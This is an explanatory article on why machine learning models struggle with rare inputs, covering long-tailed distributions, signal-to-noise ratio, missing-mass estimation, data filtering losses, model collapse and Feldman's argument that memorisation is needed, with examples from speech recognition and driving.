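# Why rare inputs are hard for machine learning: the long tail and the signal-to-noise analogy

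## What the long tail is, and what signal, noise and distribution shift mean

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples. These models tend to do well on the kinds of input that are common in their training data and worse, sometimes far worse, on kinds that are rare there. For example, a speech recogniser can transcribe one clear voice almost without error but fail badly when two people talk at once in a noisy room.

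Yang, Taherian and colleagues (2025), in *Elevating Robust Multi-Talker ASR by Decoupling Speaker Separation and Speech Recognition*, tested one recogniser on single and overlapping voices. They trained it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with one reader at a time. They measured its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words as a share of the words spoken. The WER was 1.9% on clean LibriSpeech recordings outside the training data. On LibriSpeech sentences played through loudspeakers in a real meeting room, it was between 3.6% and 3.8% with no overlap between voices, 9.6% with 10% overlap, and 34.3% with 40% overlap. The room therefore added about two percentage points to the error, and 40% overlap added about thirty more.

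The meeting-room figures use cpWER, a variant of the WER, because the classical measure does not fit long transcripts with several speakers, as von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues explain in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025). After all of each speaker's words are joined together, cpWER is the lowest error across every way of pairing transcribed speakers with real ones.

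That test involves echo and other voices but little background noise. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise in *FFASR* by simulating a single talker in furnished rooms. The mean WER of 15 leading recognisers rose from 4.4% on clean, close speech to 41.3% with the loudest background noise.

The words are often still in the recording. When Yang and colleagues first ran the recordings with 40% overlap through a program that separates the voices, the same recogniser's error fell to 4.1%. The program used all seven of the room's microphones, so part of the improvement came from extra information. *SE-DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser built for several talkers. Its error was 1.8% on one voice, 8.7% on two fully overlapping voices with added noise, and 35.6% on three. How much overlap raises the error depends on a system's design and training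 as well as on the sound.

### Why a low average can hide rare failures

A model's training set is the collection of examples from which it learns. Its test set is a separate collection that the developers hold back to check it, and generalisation is success on inputs outside the training set. Developers usually sum up generalisation as an average error, which weights each kind of input by its frequency:

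average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Here p₁ is the share of inputs that belong to kind 1, e₁ is the error on that kind, and so on. If 99 of every 100 words given to Yang and colleagues' recogniser come from a single clear voice and one comes from a meeting with 40% overlap, the average error is 0.99 × 1.9% + 0.01 × 34.3%, or about 2.2%. Removing all the errors caused by overlap would lower that average by a third of a percentage point. Reducing the error on clear speech from 1.9% to about 1.55% would lower it by the same amount.

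The same arithmetic applies to training, because most training methods minimise the average loss, a smooth stand-in for error, over the training set. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an opinion piece from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist who lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. If such scenes have probability p, failing on all of them adds only an amount of order p to a model's average loss. Training therefore does little to correct the failure, even though it will recur whenever the scene does.

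*MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven systems for multi-speaker speech handled utterances within the same recordings, so that room and microphone stayed fixed. When other talkers overlapped at least half of an utterance, word-recognition error rates were 27 to 39 percentage points higher than when there was no overlap. A reader could not infer this gap from the best system's overall word error rate of 22.5%.

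### Head, tail and Zipf's law

A subpopulation is a group of inputs similar enough that learning one helps with the others, such as recordings in one accent. The head of a distribution consists of the few common kinds of input. The long tail consists of the many kinds that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of all inputs. For driving, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's examples of the tail include an aeroplane on the road, pedestrians spilling out of a bus and loose rubbish that becomes an obstacle. The tail holds an enormous number of such scenes, so they object to the usual comparison with a needle in a haystack.

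A common model for these frequencies is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who studied word counts. Rank the kinds from most to least common. The r-th most common kind then has a probability proportional to r^(−β), i.e. to 1 divided by r to the power of β. The exponent β sets how fast the frequencies fall, and a smaller β leaves more of the total in the tail. For 1,000 kinds and two values of β the law gives these probabilities:

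| Rank of the kind | Probability if β = 1.25 | Probability if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.61% |
| 100 | 0.081% | 0.0061% |
| 1,000 | 0.0046% | 0.000061% |
| 101 to 1,000 together | 14.2% | 0.54% |

With β = 1.25, each of the 900 rarest kinds has a probability below 0.1%, yet together they account for one input in seven. With β = 2, they account for about one in 180. Even a fairly large training set misses some of them. With β = 1.25, the kind at rank 1,000 appears 0.46 times on average in 10,000 examples. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of the kinds that never appeared in the training set.

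In statistics, "long-tailed" has a narrower meaning that applies to numerical quantities, such as the size of an insurance claim. The distribution of a quantity has a long right tail if, for any fixed amount t, the chance that the quantity exceeds x + t, given that it exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows. This means that a claim that exceeds a very large amount almost certainly exceeds it by a good margin. The definition doesn't fit kinds of input, which have frequencies but no size in this sense.�ven a list of 1,000 ranks could not meet it, because no rank exceeds 1,000.

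Whether an input is rare depends on which set of inputs one counts. People in meetings interrupt each other constantly, while LibriSpeech has one reader at a time. Yang and colleagues note that developers have far less transcribed conversation than transcribed single-talker speech. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. If both contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, the difference is a subpopulation shift.

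One comparison by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large such effects can be. They tested two models of the same design on the same recordings of echoing, slightly noisy speech. The model trained on clean speech had a WER of 50.7%, while the one trained on echoing, noisy speech had a WER of 8.5%, though it also had three times as many training recordings.

### Signal, noise and decibels

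A signal is whatever one wants to detect, and noise is the random variation around it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio:

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB, signal and noise have equal power. At +8 dB, the ratio of signal power to noise power is 10^0.8, so the signal has about 6.3 times the power of the noise. At −8 dB, the ratio is 10^(−0.8), or about 0.16, so the noise has about 6.3 times the power of the signal.

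Saini and colleagues measured a recording's signal-to-noise ratio as the energy of the talker's voice reaching the microphone, divided by the energy of everything else. They counted only the moments when the talker was speaking, so that pauses would not distort the ratio. Their noisiest recordings were between −2 and 6 dB, so the voice had between 0.63 and 4 times the power of the background. Recordings at 14 dB or more, where the voice had at least 25 times the power of the background, still had a mean word error rate of 10.1%, more than double the rate for clean, close speech. Echo probably explains part of the difference.

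What counts as noise depends on the task. If two equally loud people talk at once and both need to be transcribed, each voice is the signal for its own transcript and interference for the other, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. Unlike the hum of a fan, a competing voice contains words that a recogniser can transcribe by mistake. In *Who Spoke What When?* (2026), one system often kept only the dominant voice and dropped the others, especially short interjections. He et al. found that their seven systems detected most of the overlapping speech, assigning between 71% and 93% of it to at least one speaker, but assigned only 31% to 63% to the right one.

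### Rare, noisy, ambiguous, mislabelled

Four properties of an example are easy to confuse, since any of them can make a model's error on it high.

The fallen motorcyclist is rare. A camera may film the scene in perfect light, and any human driver knows what to do, but there are few such scenes to learn from. A request for the time, spoken beside a running kitchen fan, is noisy, although it is one of the most common requests a voice assistant receives. A junction where a driver could turn left or right equally safely is ambiguous because it has several correct answers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that the training data contain only the answer the driver happened to choose. A clear recording of the word "fifteen" with the transcript "fifty" is mislabelled.

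An example can have more than one of these properties. A recording of two people talking over each other beside a coffee grinder is noisy, and for a speech recogniser trained on recordings of one person reading aloud, it is also rare.

The distinction helps show which errors can be fixed. The information limit, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is the lowest error any method could reach from the input as received. Noise can raise that limit, because no method can recover a word that the fan has drowned out completely. Ambiguity also raises it wherever the scoring accepts only one answer. Rarity does not change the limit. The motorcyclist is as visible as any other obstacle, so a model that fails on him does so because it hasn't learned enough.

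Wrong labels are especially harmful to rare classes. Suppose that one example in 1,000 belongs to a rare class and that a random 1% of all labels are wrong. Among 100,000 examples, 100 truly belong to the rare class, and 99 of them keep their label, but 999 common examples are also labeled rare. About nine in ten of the examples labeled rare are therefore common ones. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) studies this dilution mathematically for a classifier that separates two classes with a single flat boundary. In that setting, label errors at a constant rate destroy the advantage that the rare class would otherwise give a learner, while errors that cluster near the boundary are much less harmful.

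The confusion also causes a practical problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a single mislabelled example can derail boosting, a family of methods that seem suited to finding rare cases because they give extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong.

### Two senses of the signal-to-noise analogy

Most current models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in many small steps. Each step uses one or a few examples to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on those examples would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. SGD then moves every parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the calculation with other examples. If each step uses a single example, a kind of input with probability 1 in 10,000 appears in about 100 of the first million steps.

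Comparing learning to signal detection can mean two things. Literally, the noise is in the input, as when a fan drowns out a voice in a recording, and the recording's signal-to-noise ratio can be given in decibels. The comparison can also describe training, where a rare case is a weak signal and the parameter updates from everything else are the noise.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who are also promoting an in-house remedy, apply the signal-to-noise ratio to training. The updates from a rare case push the parameters in a consistent direction, but there are few of them. Common examples with several right answers push in different directions depending on which answer the data happened to record, even after the model has learned the correct odds. These random pushes accumulate as noise, and the updates from the rare case are the signal that has to stand out against it. They derive a formula for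 this ratio from an artificial data set in which 90% of the examples belong to one common, ambiguous kind, so how well it describes a real driving model is an open question.

An example can have a high SNR in the input and a low SNR in training, or the reverse. A studio recording of a language with few speakers has a high SNR in the input, but recordings in that language may contribute only a handful of updates to a speech recogniser's training. A popular voice command recorded in heavy traffic has a low SNR in the input, but if the training set holds thousands of similar recordings, their updates add up.

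## Why rare cases are scarce in training data

The updates from a rare case can add up only if the training set holds enough examples of it, and chance alone limits that number. Suppose a kind of input has probability p and a developer draws n training examples independently. The expected number of examples of that kind is pn. Each draw misses the kind with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a kind with a probability of one in a million:

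| Training examples | Expected examples of the kind | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 million | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.045% |

A case that occurs once in a million examples has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from a training set of a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million examples. If 1,000 different kinds of case are each this rare, about 368 of them will be absent from a set of a million.

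Real examples are seldom independent. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, acknowledge that this is true of language, where the chance of a word depends strongly on the words before it. Dependence usually makes a rare kind of example more likely to be missing from the data entirely. Suppose a developer cuts long recordings into clips, and one clip in a million is of a rare kind that always appears in groups of ten from the same recording. Ten million clips still contain ten rare ones on average, but these come from an average of one recording, so the chance of having none rises from 0.0045% for independent clips to about 37%.

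### Estimating what a training set lacks

A developer cannot list the kinds that a training set lacks by inspecting the set. The singletons, which are the kinds that appear exactly once, nevertheless give an estimate of the missing mass. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

missing mass ≈ number of singletons ÷ n

The estimate works because an example taken out of the set is statistically no different from the next input to arrive, as long as all are independent draws from the same distribution. The removed example's kind is missing from the other n − 1 examples only if it was a singleton. The share of examples that would have been new to the rest is therefore the number of singletons divided by n, and this share estimates the chance that the next input will be of a new kind.

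The same result follows from algebra. A kind with probability p is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the kind's probability times its chance of being absent from n − 1 examples. Summing over all kinds shows that the expected share of examples that are singletons equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 examples. Ben-Hamou and colleagues note that this share overestimates the missing mass after n examples, on average by less than 1/n.

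Suppose a team sorts 10,000 recordings into 2,000 kinds, and 1,600 of those kinds are singletons, meaning they contain only one recording. The estimated missing mass is 1,600 ÷ 10,000, or 16%, so about one new recording in six will belong to a kind that the collection lacks. If the frequencies follow a power law such as Zipf's, the team can also use these counts to predict how many new kinds more data would add. Ben-Hamou and colleagues estimate an index α by dividing the number of singletons by the number of kinds, which gives 0.8 here. They then estimate the number of new kinds from doubling the data by multiplying the number of singletons by (2^α − 1)/α. The team should therefore expect nearly 1,500 new kinds from its next 10,000 recordings.

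The estimate is reliable for long tails. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) proves that, when frequencies follow a power law, hardly any method could converge faster. The estimate can fail when frequencies fall off very quickly, because a sample may then contain no singletons while some mass is still missing. It also depends on how finely the team divides its recordings into kinds. A model that fails to fit singletons also loses accuracy on later inputs of the same kinds, and theorists have connected singletons with false statements by language models.

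### Why more data helps slowly

Under Zipf's law with exponent β and no last rank, the number of singletons grows in proportion to n^(1/β), by a theorem of Karlin's that Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate. Dividing by n shows that the missing mass shrinks in proportion to n^(1/β − 1). For β = 2 that is n^(−0.5), and four times as much data halves the missing mass. For β = 1.25 it is n^(−0.2), and halving the missing mass takes 32 times as much data. The theorem also supplies the constants:

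| Training examples | Missing mass if β = 1.25 | Missing mass if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 6.8% | 0.069% |
| 100 million | 2.7% | 0.0069% |

Most of the added examples repeat kinds the developer already has. Ten times as much data lets the developer find kinds about ten times as rare, but with β = 1.25 the missing mass falls only to 63% of its previous value.

If the number of kinds is finite, a large enough sample will probably include them all. Among 1,000 kinds with β = 1.25, the rarest has a probability of 0.0046%, so a sample of 100,000 examples has only about a 1% chance of missing it, and the missing mass falls quickly as more examples are added. However, speech and driving have no obvious limit on the number of kinds, because ordinary conditions combine to form new ones.

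Suppose that one recording in 1,000 has two people talking at once and that, independently, one in 1,000 has a coffee grinder running nearby. Both happen in one recording in a million. A training set of 100,000 recordings would contain about 100 examples of each condition, but there is about a 90% chance that it would contain no recording with both. If a third independent condition were equally rare, all three would occur together in one recording in a billion.

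Combinations are also numerous, since fifty independent conditions of this kind form 1,225 pairs. The same 100,000 recordings would contain no example of about 90% of those pairs, although roughly one new recording in 840 would contain at least two of the conditions. A developer who checked the conditions one at a time would not notice the missing pairs, because all fifty conditions would be well covered.

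Multiplying the frequencies of two conditions again assumes that they are independent. Crowded rooms produce both noise and overlapping voices, so the two occur together more often than the product of their frequencies suggests. In training data, a combination can instead be rarer than the product suggests. If a developer records regional accents only in a studio and traffic noise only with speakers of the standard accent, the training set has plenty of both but no regional accents in traffic.

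### Where and when developers collect data

The arithmetic so far assumes that training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs encountered in use. They often don't, and the mismatch usually makes rare cases even scarcer in the training data. A fleet of cars that records in Phoenix from May to September will film no snow, however far it drives. Snow has p = 0 in that collection, so the chance of missing it, (1 − p)^n, is 1 for every n. Developers can't detect this gap with the Good-Turing estimate, because it estimates the probability of unseen cases only under the distribution they sampled.

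The speech corpus *SPGISpeech 2.0* shows several of these effects together. Grossman, Park and colleagues (2025) built it because transcribed speech with several speakers is scarce. It contains 3,780 hours of professionally transcribed company earnings calls with more than 41,000 speakers, and every clip has at least two speakers. The calls consist largely of long presentations by one person, which reduced the number of suitable clips. Speakers overlap less than in other kinds of speech because they are at work and mostly take turns. They are the sort of people who join financial calls, and they talk mainly about finance. A recogniser trained on this corpus will therefore get few examples of children's speech or of people arguing.

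What people put online limits the text available for training. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 collections of mostly English text for African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Transcripts of everyday AAL conversation scored better than song lyrics or social-media posts on most automatic quality filters, but few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect the representation of AAL more than filtering does. Topics also differ by language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that its filtered Romanian web text had much less about science, mathematics and technology, and more about finance and food, than comparable English text.

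### Quality filters

Developers discard much of the data they collect. Grossman and colleagues had existing models that transcribed speech, worked out who spoke when and recognised speakers, and they excluded the earnings calls on which those models performed in the bottom decile. They also tried to remove the clips with the worst overlap and sound quality. Excluding calls based on model performance is sensible because bad performance can be a sign of a useless recording or a faulty transcript, but it also selects against whatever the earlier models had not learned.

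The effect of the exclusion on a rare kind of call depends on how often the models fail on it. If a kind makes up 1% of calls and half of those calls fall in the bottom decile, its share after the exclusion is 0.5 ÷ 90, or about 0.56%. If nine in ten fall there, its share is 0.11%. The exclusion covered the whole corpus, including the test set. Grossman and colleagues report that their best model reached a cpWER of 13.4% (ignoring punctuation and capitals), but they measured this on calls that remained after the hardest were removed, so the test cannot show how much harm the exclusion did.

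For text, researchers have measured the losses more directly. Language models are pretrained on huge collections of text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The builders of one such collection, C4, dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English, 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

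Newer filters are often trained models that score a document's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English, and 13 gave AAL the lower average score. These averages don't show how many documents a given cut-off would remove. AAL also made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The two collections draw on different sources, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

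These percentages depend on an automatic dialect classifier built from tweets, which is unreliable on web pages. When native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled AAL, they found features of AAL in 45% of those labelled with the lowest confidence and only 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used the same classifier, so part of its 42% may be junk that developers would not want, and the size of the result is less certain than its direction. The blocklist also removed some of the text it was meant to remove, since the speakers judged a larger share of the AAL texts to be inappropriate or stereotyping before filtering than after, although they agreed little with one another on those two questions.

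Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by auditing what sentences mention, which requires no dialect classifier. They ran four filters over Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the blocklist used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people. These comparisons exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't give the removal rate for all such mentions. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, but Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately filled the sample with cases on which the automatic systems disagreed.

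The likely mechanism resembles the rule in SPGISpeech 2.0. Many filters score a text by its perplexity, which measures how improbable it is under a reference language model, and discard improbable texts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a filter keeps text that resembles the reference model's training data. Language-identification programs, which usually run earlier, are also unreliable for minority dialects and small languages. The perplexity score does not show whether a text is improbable because it is garbled or because it is rare. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on memorisation also often treats valid but unusual examples as noise.

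Filters can also make whole topics scarce. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) trained one set of models on web text chosen by a popular quality filter and another on text chosen for its variety. The models trained on quality-filtered text were worse at predicting computer code, which suggests that the filter had left out pages about code. Adding code-related pages chosen for variety to the quality-filtered text gave the best overall result.

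Developers keep filtering data because it improves average results. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, several passes over a small, strictly filtered set consistently beat one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. But the average can rise even as a rare kind of example disappears from the data. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which restricting image-text data to English raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but lowered performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups.

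It is less clear how strict a filter has to be. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of filtering to removing bad data at scale and warns that small, high-quality sets lack diversity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examined a standard pipeline that keeps 2.1% of its pool and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to looser filtering. If the pool has 1,000 documents of some kind, this pipeline keeps 21 of them if they pass at the average rate, and about two if they pass at a tenth of that rate. If looser filters do little harm, much of that loss is avoidable.

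### Labelling and staging

Most speech and driving systems also need labels, such as a transcript or the correct action. The rarer a case is, the longer it takes to find one to label. If checking one recording takes ten seconds, a person searching at random for a one-in-a-million case needs about 2,800 hours on average to find the first, which is well over a year of full-time work. A developer can use an existing model to find candidates, but the model will tend to miss the kinds of cases it has not learned.

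Rare cases are often harder to label once found. Deas and colleagues needed annotators who were native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics. Their three annotators judged 1,054 texts, whereas the classifier had processed hundreds of millions. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper on languages with little written data, adds that communities often collect and check such data unpaid.

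Labelling rules can erase rare events even when the recording survives. Transcribers of the earnings calls wrote down what speakers meant to say and, following their style guide, dropped stutters, filler words and small talk such as "Hey" and "Thanks". When two people spoke at once and both were intelligible, the transcribers wrote out all of the first speaker's words and then all of the second's, so the transcript alone does not show where the voices overlapped. Grossman and colleagues used a speech recogniser to restore some of the missing words, which works to the extent that the software recognised them correctly.

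Developers can stage some rare cases, for example by paying volunteers to talk over each other in a kitchen, which is cheap and harmless. But nobody can responsibly arrange for a motorcyclist to fall in front of moving traffic, and waiting for real falls yields few recordings, most of them from cars that happened to be passing. Developers usually use dummies on closed tracks and computer simulations instead, but these differ from real roads in ways a model may learn.

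### Training on model output

Generative models, which produce text, images or sound, now supply part of the data that later models train on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name "model collapse" to the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. The models first lose the tails of the original distribution, and in the late stage their output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original.

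Repeated sampling is enough to cause the early stage, even if every model learns its training data perfectly. If a kind of example appears only once in an original set of n examples, the first model gives it a probability of 1/n. When the next training set consists of n samples from that model, the chance that it contains no example of that kind is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. If the kind is missing, the second model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. The shares of common kinds also change slightly at random in each round, but they start far from zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that, if the process runs long enough, only one kind survives.

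Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. A rare kind that appeared c times in the original data is still present after k rounds with a probability of about 1 − e^(−c·g_k), where g₁ = 1 and each later value follows from the one before as g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k). For a single copy (c = 1) the chance is 1 − e^(−g_k), which is g_(k+1). One can therefore read g_(k+1) as the chance that a single copy still has descendants after k rounds, given that each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next round, one on average. The formula gives these chances of survival:

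| Examples in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget a kind is thus roughly proportional to how often it initially appeared. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models close to this ideal would need very many rounds to forget reasonably frequent words. But by the same formula, about 590 of the 1,600 singletons in the 10,000-recording example would be gone after one round.

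Real models also add errors. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes how synthetic samples tend to contain too many of the likeliest values and too few of the unlikely ones, which speeds up the loss of rare cases. To test the effect on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model, further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it generate an artificial data set of the same size and trained the next copy on that. When they kept none of the original articles, the models lost performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" (a lower perplexity is better). Later generations produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some that the first model would never have produced, and these errors formed a new tail in the output.

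The experiment is a limited guide to current practice because the model was tiny and the text came from beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so favours common phrasing from the start. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly, though they also trained those models for twice as many passes over the data.

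Later writers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and says that even a small synthetic share can induce it. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions, and that it may be milder in realistic training. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the literature. Under one, any increase in average error counts as collapse. The definition relevant to rare inputs requires only that rare real data become under-represented, which could happen while the average error barely changes.

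Mixing in real data helps because a kind of example that was lost can return. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, claims to prove that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replace real data, and that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. The amount still matters a great deal for a singleton. If each round includes a random 10% of the original examples, the singleton re-enters once in ten rounds on average. At 1% it re-enters once in a hundred, and most of the training sets will lack it. A developer can be sure that the singleton stays only by keeping all the original data and adding synthetic data to it.

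*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* argues that small languages and dialects are most at risk because they have little real data, and the amount of generated text can easily exceed it. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure how much has already been lost. Keeping the original data would protect these languages only to the extent that the data included them. If a filter removed a dialect before the first model was trained, there are no examples of it to mix back in.

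## Learning a case from one or a few examples

A rare kind of input that reaches the training set often appears only once, like 1,600 of the 2,000 kinds of recording in the earlier example. A model then has a single example to learn from, and that example might be a mistake.

The standard textbook advice is to avoid overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of its training set along with the real patterns. Developers try to prevent it with regularisation, which penalises complicated models. A strongly regularised model would not fit a lone example that disagrees with everything around it, but neural networks usually do. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that they typically label 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly, even when they get only 50% to 80% of the test set right. The same methods reach more than 90% accuracy on the training images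 of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when every label is random. Random labels contain no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising them.

Memorising random labels does not help a model with new inputs. Feldman argues that the most accurate models still memorise so much because high accuracy on long-tailed data requires it.

### Feldman's argument

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations whose frequencies have a long tail. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, but for many subpopulations that label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data, so a model needs at least one example. Training on that example raises the model's accuracy on the whole subpopulation. The learning algorithm has no advance information about which subpopulations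 are common.

In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n appears about once. It will also make up about 1/n of future inputs, so learning it from that one example lowers the error by about 1/n. Feldman calls such subpopulations "atypical". A subpopulation a thousand times rarer, which he calls an "outlier", may also appear once by chance, but learning it gains almost nothing because it will hardly ever recur. When each appears only once, the training set alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A model that ignores subpopulations seen only once, to avoid learning outliers, therefore also misses the atypical ones, which in a long tail add up to a substantial share of inputs.

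This gives a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of unfitted singletons

The expected error is the error on new inputs, averaged over the possible training sets and the possible assignments of frequencies and labels to subpopulations. The best achievable error is the lowest average that any algorithm could reach from n examples. It is usually higher than the information limit, because it includes unavoidable mistakes on subpopulations that never appeared in training. An unfitted singleton is one that the trained model labels wrongly although it was in the training set. The factor τ₁ (tau) is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once:

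τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] ÷ E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and E is the average over such choices. The chance of being a singleton is again nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The denominator is the average of this chance, and the numerator is the average of this chance multiplied by α, both without the factor n, which cancels. Their ratio is the mean frequency of the subpopulations that had exactly one example.

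Feldman calculates the added error for a Zipf distribution with β = 1, 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a model that can only guess the singletons' labels gets nine in ten of them wrong. Its error is then at least 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about seven percentage points, above the best achievable error of 15%.

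### A worked example

A smaller case with two frequencies, adapted from one of Feldman's, shows where the cost comes from. Suppose that half of all inputs belong to 500 atypical kinds and the other half to 500,000 outlier kinds, and that a developer collects 1,000 training examples:

| | Atypical kinds | Outlier kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
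| Expected singletons | 184 | 500 |

The mean frequency of a singleton's kind is

τ₁ = (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001) ÷ 684 ≈ 0.00027

Suppose also that there are two labels and each kind is equally likely to have either. The missing mass is 68%, and every model has to guess on those inputs, so the best achievable error is 34%. A model that memorises every training label achieves this error. A model that also guesses on the 684 singletons gets half of them wrong, which adds 342 × 0.00027, or about nine percentage points, to the error.

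Most of those singletons were worthless. If the developer knew which 500 came from outlier kinds, the model could guess on them and lose only 0.025 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 6.7 points if it guessed on 500 randomly chosen singletons.

The accuracy lost by ignoring singletons depends on how much of the data belongs to kinds with a frequency near 1/n. Suppose 25 common kinds, each with a frequency of 2%, replace the 500 atypical ones. Each common kind then has about 20 examples and is almost never a singleton. The training set still contains 500 singletons, but all of them are outliers, and ignoring them lowers accuracy by only the 0.025 points. Feldman proves that ignoring singletons loses little accuracy in general when a wide gap in frequency separates the common kinds from the extremely rare ones. A Zipf distribution has no such gap, so as the training set grows and some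 kinds become common enough to appear many times, others that were too rare to matter take their place near 1/n.

### Rare examples and wrong labels

A wrong label on a common kind of input is easy to detect. If a training set has thousands of recordings of the word "fifteen" and one is transcribed as "fifty", that transcript conflicts with the others, and a model that fits it gains nothing and may do worse on similar recordings. But if the set has only one recording of a village name in the local accent, the other recordings provide no evidence for or against its transcript. The rest of the data doesn't predict a rare input's label, whether the label is right or wrong.

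Feldman extends his bound to this situation. Fitting a singleton remains the best choice as long as its given label is more likely to be right than any other label. Each unfitted singleton then adds τ₁ × κ to the expected error, where κ (kappa) is the probability of the given label minus that of the next most probable one. If there are two possible labels and a random 5% of examples are mislabeled, κ is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. In the worked example, about 34 of the 684 singletons would then have wrong labels, but fitting all 684 would still be best. The model would be wrong about those 34 kinds whenever they recurred, but right about the other 650.

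This condition can fail for rare classes. In the earlier example with a class of one in 1,000 and 1% of labels wrong, about nine in ten of the examples labelled rare were common ones. Unless something else about such an input shows that it is rare, its label is probably wrong, and fitting it is a mistake. Feldman expects the condition to hold on most benchmark data sets, which have few wrong labels, mostly on hard examples. He suggests that tuning for accuracy on such data has led developers to methods that memorise aggressively.

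### Measuring memorisation in real networks

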